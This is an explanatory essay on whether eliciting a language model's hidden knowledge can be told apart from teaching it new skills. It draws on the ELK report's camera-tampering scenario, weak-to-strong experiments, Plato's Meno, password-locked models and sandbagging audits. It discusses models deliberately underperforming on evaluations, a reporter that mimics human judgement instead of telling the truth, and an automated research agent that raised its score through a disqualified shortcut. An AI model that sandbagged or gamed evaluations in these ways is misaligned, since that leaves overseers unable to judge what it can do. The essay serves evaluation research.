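# Is the distinction between eliciting knowledge and learning new skills well defined?

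## What the question is and why people ask it

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can become much better at a task after a little extra training or a reworded request. Researchers call this elicitation if they think the model already had the knowledge or skill but failed to show it, and new learning (or teaching, or creation) if they think the model lacked it. It can be hard to tell which of these has happened.

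Suppose a model has to pick a plant's family from a list of twenty, based on a description of the plant. It gets 5% right, no better than guessing. Its developers then train it on 200 descriptions labeled with the correct family, and it gets 70% right on new descriptions.

The model may have already learned from plant handbooks in its earlier training that, for example, square stems are linked to the mint family. But when given a description, it mostly continued describing the plant, as a handbook would, or gave a common name when the marking scheme required a family. In that case, the 200 examples taught it only what sort of answer to give. Alternatively, the model may have had no usable link between stems and families, and learned the patterns from ten examples per family. Both explanations predict 5% before and 70% after, as does a mixture in which the model knew some of the families and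 learned the others. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a skill a model has but does not display can look exactly like a skill it lacks, and that accuracy can climb with more data in either case.

### The parts of a language model

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that combines them with an input text to calculate a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. This calculation produces intermediate numbers, called activations, which change with the input while the weights stay the same.

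Pretraining sets the model's weights by adjusting them a little at a time, over an enormous body of text, so that the model predicts the next word better. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose, like the 200 plant descriptions. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a person or a program grades them, and the training makes answers like the well-graded ones more likely. A prompt is the text that a user gives the model, which may include a few worked examples. It changes the activations but not the weights.

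The base model here is the model before the prompt, probe or training whose effect someone wants to judge, though many papers use the term only for a model that has just had pretraining. A probe is a small separate model that learns to predict something from the base model's activations. Prompts, probes, repeated sampling and further training are all readout methods, which are ways of getting an answer out of a model. Further training fits this category less well because the same procedure can bring out an old skill and put in a new one.

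People care about the difference largely because of safety testing. *Bits That Count*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, points out in its lay summary that a model that could already do something dangerous, given the right prompt, is a different risk from a model that could not. Donoway and colleagues add that a hidden skill may take very little data and computing power to unlock, which puts it within reach of people with few resources. In the plant example, the number of examples needed appears to be 200 either way, but somebody has to supply correct labels if the model lacks the botanical knowledge, whereas if the model has it, a user who knows nothing about plants may stumble on a prompt that works. The same question underlies the superficial alignment hypothesis (roughly, that fine-tuning mostly brings out what pretraining put in) and the dispute over whether reinforcement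 learning on mathematics gives models new abilities.

### Where the distinction came from

Much of the vocabulary comes from a December 2021 report by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group that works on making AI systems safe. The report, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), imagines a "SmartVault", a building full of sensors and actuators that guards a diamond. A learned predictor takes in the camera feed and a candidate sequence of actions, and outputs the video that the camera would show if the building carried them out. The system then executes actions whose predicted video people would rate highly. But some action sequences tamper with the camera, so that the video shows a diamond on its pedestal after the real one has gone. Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor must in some sense "know" (their quotation marks) about the tampering,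 since otherwise it could not have predicted what the doctored camera would show.

They first proposed attaching a second output, a "reporter", that shares the predictor's internal computation, and training it on questions about simple situations where people are sure of the answer. They hoped it would keep answering truthfully in situations too complicated for people to follow. This can work only if the predictor already understands those situations, because people can't label examples of tampering they can't detect, so the training data can't teach the reporter about it.

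They then described how the plan could fail. One possible reporter, the direct translator, converts the predictor's understanding of the situation into human terms. Another, the human simulator, works out what a person would conclude from watching the video. As with the plants, the two work very differently inside but score the same, because they give identical answers to the easy training questions. Training therefore doesn't favor the translator, and if people ever mislabel an example, it favors the simulator.

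Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) have since formalised this worry in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They prove that no training strategy that works by feedback and depends only on an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an agent that honestly reports its beliefs, even if all the feedback is correct. The theorem leaves open how often such training goes wrong. Friedl and colleagues also clear up an ambiguity in the word "latent". In the 2021 problem it has to mean hidden from the people who ask the questions. In much of the later literature, a latent skill is one that the model has but does not display, and that is the meaning at issue here.

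OpenAI's researchers took the idea into the laboratory. People may one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves, and Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small model supervising a large one as a stand-in. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They fine-tuned a large model on those flawed labels. Finally, for comparison, they fine-tuned the large model on correct labels and called its score the ceiling. Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

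PGR = (student's score − weak supervisor's score) / (ceiling − weak supervisor's score)

With a supervisor at 60%, a ceiling of 80% and a student at 70%, the gap recovered is one half.

Student models nearly always outperform the weaker models that supervise them. On 22 language benchmarks, a GPT-4 model trained by a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two, and nearly 80% when the training also rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions. Results on chess puzzles were mixed, and students with the smallest supervisors recovered almost none of the gap. When the task was to predict which chatbot replies people prefer, plain fine-tuning usually recovered around 10%. OpenAI's public announcement, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), reported that a GPT-2-level model could elicit "most of GPT-4's capabilities", which is a fair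 description of the language results but overstates the others.

Burns and colleagues reason that a strong student can outperform its weak supervisor because the supervisor doesn't need to teach it anything and only has to "elicit what the strong model already knows". Where the supervisor is wrong, its labels are wrong too, so a student that learned everything from the labels would repeat the supervisor's mistakes and have a recovered gap of zero. Any improvement beyond that must come from somewhere else, and pretraining is the obvious candidate.

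This inference has a gap, though perhaps a small one. If the supervisor's mistakes were random, like typing errors, a student with no prior knowledge of the task could average them out and outperform the supervisor. Burns and colleagues say that the mistakes in their labels depend on the particular example, so they are not random in this way. Averaging may still account for some of the student's improvement over the supervisor.

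The ceiling poses a larger difficulty. Burns and colleagues say it intuitively corresponds to everything the strong model knows, and they measure it by fine-tuning on correct labels. But the plant developers also fine-tuned on correct labels, and nobody could say whether that had taught the model anything.

### The same hope in 2025 and 2026

Later work largely repeats this premise. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) starts from the claim that a model often has relevant knowledge before its outputs reliably express it. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), Wen, Ankner and colleagues hold that pretrained models already represent concepts such as truthfulness and mathematical correctness, so developers should not have to teach them much about these.

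Their experiment is better evidence than the weak-to-strong results because it has no teacher. The method starts from a handful of randomly labelled examples and searches for a complete set of labels that the model can easily predict from one another, subject to simple rules (two different answers to one question cannot both be true). It then fine-tunes the model on those labels. Even a carefully tuned prompt had often left the models at chance on the three benchmarks. On two of them, judging factual claims and checking solutions to school mathematics problems, the method matched training on correct labels. The models went from guessing to scoring well without being given any correct answers, so it is hard to say that the training taught them the answers.

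Wen and colleagues also designed a task on which their own method would fail. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, but told the model only to pick the better poem. It did no better than guessing. A model of that size can presumably find the word "sun" in a poem, but its instructions didn't include this criterion. A few labels would have supplied it. Whether those labels would have elicited an old skill or taught a new preference depends on what one counts as the task.

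Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) used the weak-to-strong problem to test automated research. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 searched for better ways to train a strong model from a weak one. Two human researchers had recovered 0.23 of the performance gap in seven days of tuning earlier methods, and the agents reached 0.97 in five more days. One agent found that on mathematics it could ignore the weak teacher and have the strong model choose the most common answer. Anthropic disqualified this method, but it shows that a score can rise even when training has neither elicited the intended skill nor taught it.

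In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues applied one of the agents' methods to the larger Claude Sonnet 4 and saw a gain of half a point, within the noise. They suspect "an elicitation failure on our part" and list richer ways of questioning the model that they had not tried. They may well be right, but the same explanation could be offered for any failure. Unless we limit the methods that can be tried, no result could show that a model lacks a skill.

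### What "well defined" would require

Mathematicians call something well defined when it does not depend on how one writes it down. The value of one half is well defined, but its numerator is not, because it is 1 in 1/2 and 2 in 2/4. For "the model already had the skill" to be well defined, the verdict should not change when one uses a different readout method, divides the skill into parts differently, or moves an arbitrary cut-off. The corresponding objections are relativity to the readout, composition, and degree.

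In the 2023 experiments by Burns and colleagues, how much a model appeared to know depended on the method used to read out its knowledge. On a subset of the language benchmarks, they trained a probe on the strong model's final activations, using correct labels, and got 72% on average. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. When they first fine-tuned the model on the weak supervisor's flawed labels and then trained the probe, it reached 78%. It is not obvious which figure measures what the model knew at the outset. Choosing the highest makes it less likely that existing knowledge is missed, but fine-tuning can teach a model a great deal given enough data, and this rule would credit the base model with all of it. Choosing the lowest would count nearly every skill as new learning whenever the prompt was clumsy. So one has to limit how many examples or how much computing power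 the readout may use, and what counts as knowledge the model already had then depends largely on that limit.

The complaint about composition is that a model can have all the parts of a skill without having the whole. Suppose that before training, the plant model could recognise a square stem in a description and list the features of the mint family on request, but never put the two together. Someone who looks at the parts (often called primitives) will say that training elicited the skill, while someone who looks at the whole will say that training created it. Christiano and colleagues give a similar example, in which an imagined predictor stores what is at each position in space, whereas a person thinks about whether the diamond is in the vault or in a robber's pack. A short program could work out where the diamond is from the stored positions, so it seems natural to say that the predictor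 knew, but this becomes less natural the longer the program has to be. If skills are divided finely enough, every skill of every network consists of additions, multiplications and a few other simple operations, all of which the untrained network could already perform.

Theoretical work shows most clearly how the distinction can be a matter of degree. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) studies a simplified network whose inputs are lists of d numbers. The task depends on one weighted sum of those numbers, which corresponds to a single direction in d-dimensional space. Pretraining has narrowed that direction down to a subspace of s dimensions, but the strong model has not yet found it. The paper proves that training on a weak model's outputs finds the direction, to a good approximation, in roughly s^(3/2) steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. A learner that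 doesn't start with the subspace needs at least on the order of d samples. If d is 10,000 and s is 100, that is about 1,000 steps compared with at least on the order of 10,000 samples.

Awano and Suzuki call this eliciting pretrained knowledge, and also say that the model acquires the direction through the training. Both descriptions are accurate. If s were 1, the model would have had the direction from the start, apart from its sign, and if s were equal to d, it would have had no useful information about the direction. Between those values, the case changes gradually from elicitation to new learning, and no value of s is an obvious boundary.

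The distinction need not have a sharp boundary to be useful. No exact temperature separates cold bath water from hot, but the two words still work because some baths are plainly one or the other. Christiano similarly argues, in the abstract of a talk that Gerlach posted under the title *Eliciting latent knowledge*, that elicitation would go much of the way towards safe deployment even if it worked only in straightforward cases, where there is little doubt about what the model knows.

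Temperature, however, is easier to measure consistently than elicitation. Two good thermometers will show the same bath as warmer. But a researcher who counts training examples and one who counts computing power could rank the same two skills in opposite orders, and both could reasonably claim to have measured how close the base model already was to each skill.

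## The geometry lesson in Plato's Meno

The best-known early philosophical discussion of how to tell old knowledge from new is a geometry lesson in Plato's *Meno*, a dialogue from the fourth century BC (translated by W. R. M. Lamb, 1924). Meno, a young aristocrat, asks how anyone can search for a thing without already knowing what it is. Socrates answers that the soul learned everything before birth, so what people call learning is recollection. When Meno asks him to show this, Socrates has Meno call over one of his slaves, a boy who speaks Greek but has never studied geometry. He tells Meno to watch whether the boy recollects or learns from Socrates.

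Vlastos (1965), in *Anamnesis in the Meno*, points out that readers of Greek philosophy can rarely compare a theory with its evidence, but that here they can examine the lesson before they consider the theory.

### Who supplies what

Socrates draws a square in the sand with sides two feet long. The boy works out that its area is four square feet and that a square with twice the area would have eight. Socrates asks how long the sides of that larger square would be. The boy answers, "Clearly, Socrates, double," meaning four feet.

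Socrates draws the square with four-foot sides and points out that it contains four squares the size of the first. The boy sees that it is four times as large, when they wanted one twice as large. Socrates then gets him to agree that the side must be longer than two feet and shorter than four. The boy tries three, but that gives an area of nine square feet, and they need eight. When Socrates asks again how long the side should be, the boy says he does not know.

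The boy comes up with both wrong answers himself and does much of the arithmetic that refutes them. Another guess of the same sort would have had little chance of being right, because the side is √8 feet, about 2.83, and no fraction equals that exactly. Socrates seems to allow for this. He invites the boy to point to the line if he would rather not calculate its length, but the boy can't do that either. A commentary on MIT OpenCourseWare suggests that this invitation may be the most significant sentence in the dialogue.

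Socrates starts again with the two-foot square and adds three more like it to make a four-foot square. He then draws a line from corner to corner across each small square, so that the four lines enclose a tilted square in the middle. He asks how large the tilted square is, and the boy says he does not understand. Socrates breaks the question up and asks whether each line cuts its small square in half. The boy agrees that it does. He counts four of these halves in the tilted square and two in the original one, and says that four is twice two. The tilted square therefore has an area of eight square feet. Socrates asks which line it comes from, and the boy points to the corner-to-corner line. Socrates tells him that the experts call it the diagonal and credits him with the theorem.

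Socrates supplies the diagonal, the idea that solves the problem. He draws it before the boy has mentioned anything like it, and he names it. The boy does the counting and recognises that the diagonal is the side they were looking for.

### Recollection or leading questions

Socrates argues that the boy's answers were all his own opinions. The boy did not know the solution beforehand, so he must already have had true opinions about it, which the questions stirred up "like a dream". If people kept questioning him in different ways, he would eventually understand the matter as exactly as anyone. Nobody has taught him geometry in this life, so Socrates concludes that he must have acquired it before he was born.

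Course notes on MIT OpenCourseWare include among this argument's premises that nobody told the boy what to say during the questioning. Most readers doubt this premise. If Socrates had turned nearly all of his last questions into statements, such as "this line cuts the square in half", he would have given an ordinary geometry lesson. Leading questions are a standard way of teaching mathematics.

Plato's defenders can reply that the boy can check each step himself instead of taking Socrates' word for it. He can see that the line halves the square, and he can count the halves. Equally leading questions could get him to say that Rome was founded in 753 BC, but he couldn't check that date from a drawing. He also doesn't simply agree with everything, since he gives up two confident answers when the arithmetic contradicts them and says so when he is lost.

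This is a good reply, but it supports less than Plato claims. It shows that the boy could recognise a solution, but Socrates had asked him to find one, and he had failed. Socrates also omits a possibility when he says that the boy must either have acquired the knowledge earlier or always had it. The boy may have acquired it during the lesson, by reasoning from what he already knew.

The lesson also has no control, because Socrates never draws a wrong line to see what the boy will say about it. He could have drawn a line from a corner to the middle of an opposite side and asked whether it halves the square. That line cuts the square into pieces of one and three square feet, so the boy would have said no if he was checking and yes if he was only being agreeable.

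### Having knowledge and being ready to acquire it

Plato's student Aristotle offers terms for such cases in *De anima* II.5, where he distinguishes three senses in which someone is a "knower". Any human being is a knower in the first sense, because humans are the kind of creature that can acquire knowledge. A person who has learned to read and write is a knower in a stronger sense, because she can use what she has learned whenever she wants to, if nothing prevents her. A person who is currently recognising a letter A is a knower in the fullest sense.

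A child has to be taught to read, but once she can read, she needs only a page in front of her to start. Aristotle treats these as different kinds of change. Burnyeat (2002), in *De Anima II 5*, explains that in ordinary alteration a thing loses one quality and gains another from the same range, as when cold water becomes hot. A reader who starts reading loses no quality in this way. *Taste and Smell* quotes Aristotle's description of her kind of change as a "preservation" of what was there potentially.

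Eliciting knowledge is like giving a page to someone who can read, while learning a new skill is like learning to read. The boy's arithmetic fits the first description, since he answers "four" when Socrates asks him what twice two is. His solution to the problem of doubling the square fits neither very well. He couldn't produce it at will, as a reader can read, but he was much closer to it than a newborn baby, who is also a knower in Aristotle's weakest sense.

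In 1994 the philosopher Robert Audi drew a distinction that fits the boy better, between a dispositional belief and a disposition to believe. A dispositional belief is one that a person already holds, whether or not she is thinking about it. One of the Gifford Lectures gives the example of the date of Rome's foundation, which the lecturer had believed for many years without always having it in mind. A disposition to believe is a readiness to form a belief one does not yet hold. Few people have considered whether a giraffe would fit in their bathroom, but most would say no as soon as someone asked. The two can be hard to tell apart from outside, because both lead to a prompt answer.

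Plato needs the boy to have had a dispositional belief about the diagonal, but the lesson shows only that he was disposed to believe the theorem when Socrates took him through it. He was just as disposed to believe something false, since a single question led him to say that a square of twice the area has sides of twice the length. If giving an opinion as his own shows that it was already in him, then his mistakes were already in him too.

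Dispositions to believe are also easy to have. Anyone who can follow short steps is disposed to believe a very long theorem, given enough questions, but it would be odd to say that they knew it all along. A range of cases lies between that person and someone who needs one small reminder. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* defends a theory of belief partly because it can handle "in-between" cases, in which it is not quite right to say either that a person has a belief or that she lacks it.

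### What a model would do if it tried

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt to language models an old account of human ability, on which a person can do something when she would do it if she tried. They propose that a model has a capability if it reliably succeeds when it tries under some set of background conditions. These conditions include the prompt and the procedure for choosing each next word from the model's probabilities.

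They say a model is "trying" to do a task if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at that task. This doesn't imply that the model has a will. They propose testing for trying by changing the question. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it is adding, its answer should change when the 23 becomes a 24, and should stay the same when the question asks for "the sum of" the two numbers. A model instructed to output 57 whatever the question also gives the right answer, but it fails the test because it would output 57 for 24 + 34 as well.

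The test is meant to exclude lucky or irrelevant successes. Harding and Sharadin imagine Kevin, who separates Ming vases from forgeries without error because he has memorised these particular vases. His score is no evidence that he can detect forgeries. Harding and Sharadin would have evaluators discard answers that were not attempts at the task, then look for conditions in which the remaining answers are reliably correct.

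On this view, some changes affect only whether or how well a model attempts a task, and leave the model itself the same. Worked examples in a prompt can get it to attempt the right task, and asking it to reason step by step makes its attempts more likely to succeed.

Harding and Sharadin treat fine-tuning differently. They identify a model by its architecture and weights, so fine-tuning produces a second model. They argue that this is the only principled view, because fine-tuning differs only in degree from training a new model that starts from the old one's weights. The developers in the plant example therefore had two models. The second scored 70%, which leaves open whether the first would have succeeded if it had tried. Harding and Sharadin accept that if fine-tuning a model to do something takes very little computing power, that is indirect evidence that the model could already do it.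 They suggest the amount needed might measure how hard the capability is to elicit.

The line between a model and its background conditions is partly a matter of choice, as they acknowledge. They suggest that whatever evaluators hold fixed in all their tests belongs to the model. When software chains several calls to a model in complicated ways, they would count the result as a new model. Two laboratories that hold different things fixed could therefore disagree about whether "the model" has a skill, even if both used the same weights.

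Harding and Sharadin raise the hardest case against their own account. Reinforcement learning from people's preferences between answers can make a model much less likely to produce hate speech. They think it usually leaves the ability in place and changes how often the model tries. But if the training worked perfectly, so that no prompt could get the model to try, most people would say the ability was gone, even though it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. They mention a possible fix, which requires that some action leading to success be practically available to the model, and they measure availability by the probability of the relevant outputs. That deals with the example, but probability has no natural cut-off, so having an ability becomes a matter of degree.

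*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) later built the definition into a general scheme for testing. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises a problem for the test for trying. It argues that very different systems can produce the same outputs, so good output alone cannot show that a system has a human-like competence. Harding and Sharadin largely concede this. Their test cannot distinguish two capabilities that always lead to the same behaviour, and they expect that researchers will sometimes have to look inside the model.

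People can also underestimate competence. According to *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), researchers who study language models nearly always worry that good scores hide a lack of competence, and seldom that bad scores hide competence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example of the second problem. A base model may be unable to answer in the format a test requires, but still show its competence in the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers.

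Meno's slave boy tried twice to double the square and failed both times, then succeeded with the help of Socrates' drawing and questions. Since Harding and Sharadin require success in only some set of conditions, he seems to have the ability on their account, at least for this square. They exclude prompts that give the model the answer to repeat, but the boy did more than repeat, and a prompt can supply a method without stating the answer. It is also unclear what he was trying to do, because he would have said "four", "two" and "twice" whether he was working towards the doubled square or just counting triangles.

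They would also want to see the boy succeed with many squares, but Plato shows only one. Socrates is sure that the boy could do the same with all of geometry, but he doesn't test him on anything else. He could have come back the next day with a three-foot square and asked the boy to double its area, without drawing the diagonal for him. Success would have shown that the boy now had a method, but not whether he had it before the lesson. The lesson itself shows only what the boy could come to accept when asked these questions.

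## A skill hidden behind a password

Plato's readers can't check what the boy knew before the lesson, but researchers can set up a language model so that they know what it can already do. They train it to do a task well when the prompt contains a certain password and badly otherwise, then test whether someone without the password can recover the good performance. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues introduced these password-locked models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024).

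A locked model learns to imitate a strong model when the password is present and a much weaker one otherwise. Without the password, it therefore seems to be a weak model performing as well as it can.

The password gives experimenters a measurement that the developers of the plant model never had. Typing it in shows what the model could already do, provided the password itself doesn't help with the task. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) made this condition a rule of a contest in which one team locked some models and another tried to spot the locked ones. Suppose a meaningless string of characters raises a model's score on chemistry questions from 25% to 65%. The string contains no chemistry, so the extra 40 points must come from the model's weights.

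### One demonstration can be enough

Greenblatt and colleagues locked models of about seven billion weights on four main tasks: writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining mistakes in code, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. They then fine-tuned the locked models without the password, using correct answers, which they call demonstrations.

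On tasks with long answers, a single demonstration, repeated many times in training, was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU, which is multiple-choice, took a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because a multiple-choice answer gives the model less information than a worked solution and is easier to memorise. On the code explanations, performance rose quickly but levelled off below the score the model reached with the password.

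A solution to one programming problem can't teach a model to program, so that result only makes sense as elicitation. A second result also suggests elicitation. When Greenblatt and colleagues locked a model on both coding and mathematics, training on demonstrations of one also unlocked the other. Training on one group of MMLU subjects likewise improved performance on the rest, though by varying amounts, even when each group had its own password. Coding demonstrations contain little mathematics, so the training had probably weakened a general habit of imitating the weak model.

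However, a gain that spreads to other tasks does not prove that a model was locked. Taylor and colleagues trained an ordinary, unlocked model on one coding demonstration, and its score on a set of reasoning problems rose by 10 points.

The number of demonstrations needed is also an awkward measure of how close a model is to a skill, because it depends on how the skill was locked. In a toy experiment, Greenblatt and colleagues taught small networks to apply simple functions to lists of numbers. Some networks learned the functions first and the lock afterwards, while others trained on locked data from the start. Those trained on locked data from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock to the same extent, although the hidden skill was the same.

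They also tried reinforcement learning, which often worked, but only if the model's weak answers were right often enough to provide rewards for training. A model imitating a very poor mathematician hardly ever produced a good solution, so training recovered less of its skill, even though the password would have unlocked it at once.

### Methods that disagree about the same model

Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, compared a wider range of readout methods. Besides ordinary password locks, they built a tougher kind using circuit breaking, which trains the model to change its internal activations as well as its answers when the password is missing. On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the hidden skill behind both kinds of lock, but activation steering, which adjusts the activations while the model is running, did not. On coding tasks, only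 fine-tuning got past the tougher lock.

In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) later tried several methods on Mistral models that Hofstätter and colleagues had locked in these two ways. Each lock was applied to a pretrained version of the model and to one tuned to follow instructions. The table gives the rounded percentage of correct answers. The last row shows Niyigaba and colleagues' own method, which trains only a few parts of the network, chosen because their activity changes when the model underperforms.

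| Readout method | Password lock, pretrained | Password lock, instruction-tuned | Circuit-broken, pretrained | Circuit-broken, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 58 | 51 | 27 | 28 |
| Supplying the first words of the answer | 57 | 50 | 61 | 25 |
| Adding random noise to the weights | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28 | 18 | 58 | 29 |
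| Training selected parts | 52 | 52 | 57 | 39 |

With five worked examples, the password-locked pretrained model scored 58% and the circuit-broken one scored 27%. With fine-tuning, they scored 28% and 58%. An evaluator who relied on worked examples would therefore think the circuit-broken model was much weaker, while one who relied on fine-tuning would think it was much stronger. Prompting also covers methods that give different results, since the circuit-broken model scored 27% with worked examples but 61% with the other kind of prompt.

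Fine-tuning may do badly here partly because it used too few demonstrations. In their main experiments, on models prompted to underperform, Niyigaba and colleagues fine-tuned on only four. If they used as few on these models, the low scores fit the earlier finding that multiple-choice questions need hundreds. The table also omits the scores with the password, so we can't tell how much of the hidden skill even the best method failed to recover.

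The poor result for steering may not last. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) claims in its title that another way of altering activations does as well as fine-tuning, although the method reaches its limit with circuit-broken locks. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) also reports unlocking models by altering their activations without changing their weights. For password locks, however, grafting takes its target from activations recorded with the password present, and Niyigaba and colleagues observe that an evaluator who has the password doesn't need to elicit anything.

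Experimenters who treat the highest score as the measure of what a model could already do may be counting skill that the training taught. That risk is small for the results in the table, because a few examples are unlikely to have taught the models the subject matter. But one of Taylor and colleagues' locked models gained about 35 points on a set of computer-security challenges from a single demonstration, and only 13 from the password. The other 22 points could be skill that the password failed to unlock, or something the model learned from the demonstration. The password score is therefore only a minimum estimate of the skill the model already had.

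A demonstration can certainly teach. Taylor and colleagues also tested models at noughts and crosses against an opponent that always gave the same reply to the same moves. After training on one successful game, most models, locked or not, scored close to 100%. They could do that by repeating the moves in the demonstration, without understanding the game any better.

### Which prompts should count

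Locked models suggest a simple definition, that a model has a skill if some prompt gets it to perform well. Greenblatt and colleagues use a version of this but require the prompt to be "reasonable", meaning that it must not effectively provide the skill itself. For example, a prompt can ask the model to translate French words as a professional translator would, but it can't include a French–English dictionary. They intend the definition to cover what people could get from a model through prompts alone, so it excludes skills that only fine-tuning would bring out, even if that fine-tuning is easy.

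*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) instead counts a skill as present if the model's average performance over a range of prompts is well above a baseline. A locked model would fail that test, since almost every prompt anyone would think of gets a weak answer. The paper calls such a skill "latent" if prompting or steering can bring it out, but applying that category still requires deciding which prompts to allow.

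The difficulty is easier to see with a small task. The last digit of a book's 13-digit ISBN is a check digit, calculated from the other twelve. One multiplies those twelve digits alternately by 1 and 3, adds the results, and finds the digit that brings the total to a multiple of ten. For 978030640615 the total is 93, so the check digit is 7. Suppose a model usually gets this digit wrong when asked for it directly.

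When someone adds "think step by step" to the prompt, the model starts answering correctly. The added words don't include the rule about multiplying by 1 and 3, so the rule must have come from the weights. The model probably needed to write out the sum before answering.

A single worked example is harder to judge. If it gives only the twelve digits and the answer 7, countless rules would fit it, so a model that then succeeds with other books has probably recognised the task and already knew the rule. If the example writes out every multiplication and the total of 93, it shows nearly the whole procedure, and a model that had never come across an ISBN might copy it.

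If the prompt fully describes the rule, the model only has to follow it. Success would then be good evidence that the model can follow instructions and do small sums, but no evidence that it already knew how to check an ISBN. Socrates' last questions to the boy were rather like this prompt. The prompt alone isn't enough, since a model that couldn't add would still fail. If the skill under test were "calculating check digits when given the rule", the model might well have had it from the start.

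Without some limit on the prompt, the definition counts far too many skills as ones the model already has. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, prove that there is a single transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that can compute anything a computer can if it gets the right prompt. They designed this network to carry out instructions step by step, so each prompt is in effect a program. If any prompt were allowed, the network would count as having every computable skill, even those nobody has written a program for yet. It seems more accurate to say that its one skill is running programs.

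Their network is an idealisation that does exact arithmetic and can take as many steps as it needs. The result doesn't carry over to every transformer. Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) prove in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* that for a given single layer of a transformer, there are sets of examples that no prompt, however long, can make it reproduce. But ordinary language models can follow many instructions, which is enough to cause the problem.

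The limit should be on how much the prompt reveals about the task, which some researchers try to measure in bits. Limiting the prompt's length would not work very well, because a password could run to hundreds of meaningless characters, while a dozen words could convey most of the ISBN rule.

Another safeguard is to try the same prompt on a model known to lack the skill. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports such a test with tuned prefixes, which are strings of numbers placed in front of the input and adjusted by training. Because such a prefix might learn the task by itself, the experiment used a GPT-2 network with random weights as a control. On that network, the prefixes did barely better than always giving the most common answer.

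This is good evidence that the prefix doesn't do everything alone. But the test would miss a prefix that states the full ISBN rule, because a random network can't follow an explanation. A fairer control would be a model that follows instructions well but has never seen an ISBN, which would be hard to find. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) argues that tuned prompts can fail on tasks that differ substantially from everything in pretraining, but acknowledges a similar problem, that for the largest models it may be hard to say which tasks those are.

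### What a failed attempt licenses

Greenblatt and colleagues point out that even with a limit on prompts, it is difficult to show that a model lacks a skill, since the right prompt may be hard to find. Taylor and colleagues knew of no reliable way to verify that a model had lost a skill, so their contest rules did not let the ordinary models' scores fall more than five points below those of the models they came from. One of the ordinary models was a small model padded with extra layers that did nothing. The auditors expected better performance from a model of its apparent size, and put the chance that it was hiding something at 95%.

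Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* explains what a developer must assume to conclude from a low score after fine-tuning that a model will do no better in use. The developer must assume that a model holding back on the test also held back on the training tasks, because otherwise the training had nothing to correct. In the essay's example, ten dangerous tasks are split at random into five for training and five for testing. Colluding with other models is one of the test tasks, and the training would not correct a model that underperforms only on that task.

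The training must also penalise the model for holding back. It won't if the people who write the demonstrations are worse at the task than the model is, or if graders can't tell a good answer from a mediocre one. Finally, the training has to succeed in removing the behaviour it penalises. A handful of expensive demonstrations may be too few to do this, and in reinforcement learning the model might never try the strategy that would earn a good grade.

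Training on the test task itself makes the first assumption safer, but it may also teach the model the skill. Redwood Research gives the example of behaving harmfully when the date 2024 appears in the prompt, which even GPT-2 could probably learn. Training on different tasks reduces that risk but may leave the skill locked. Taylor and colleagues found that training a model on demonstrations of tasks where it wasn't sandbagging did little to unlock the task where it was sandbagging. Greenblatt and colleagues had found that training on one skill could unlock others, but all of those skills were locked to begin with.

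A failed attempt to elicit a skill is evidence that the model lacks it, and the strength of that evidence depends on how often the method works on models known to have such skills. Suppose evaluators think it equally likely that a model has a skill or lacks it, and that their method succeeds with nine out of ten models that have the skill and never with a model that lacks it. If the method fails, the chance that the model has the skill drops from 50% to about 9%. If the method succeeds with only three in ten models that have the skill, a failure lowers the chance only to about 41%.

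Experiments on locked models can supply such a record, but only for the kinds of lock that people have built. Redwood Research notes that a model that came to underperform on its own might do so through a different mechanism, although success against a varied set of locks would make this less worrying. Greenblatt and colleagues add that their models' strong answers may have been unusually easy to elicit because they had specifically trained the models to give them.

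Heavier training makes failure stronger evidence that a model lacked the skill beforehand, but makes success weaker evidence that it had the skill. If a model still can't answer chemistry questions after training on thousands of correct answers, it probably couldn't have answered them before. But if it can, the training may have taught it the chemistry. With a short, uninformative prompt, success is strong evidence that the skill was already there, and failure is weak evidence that it wasn't.

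A password-lock test can determine whether a given readout method, within a given budget, recovers a skill that the model shows when its prompt contains a password with no information about the task.

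## Facts a probe finds and the model does not say

A password brings out a hidden skill in the model's answers, but a probe reads the activations directly, so it could in principle find facts that the model never states. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for such facts in three language models without changing the models' weights. Some other researchers search for unstated facts by training a model further.

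### Ranking answers instead of generating them

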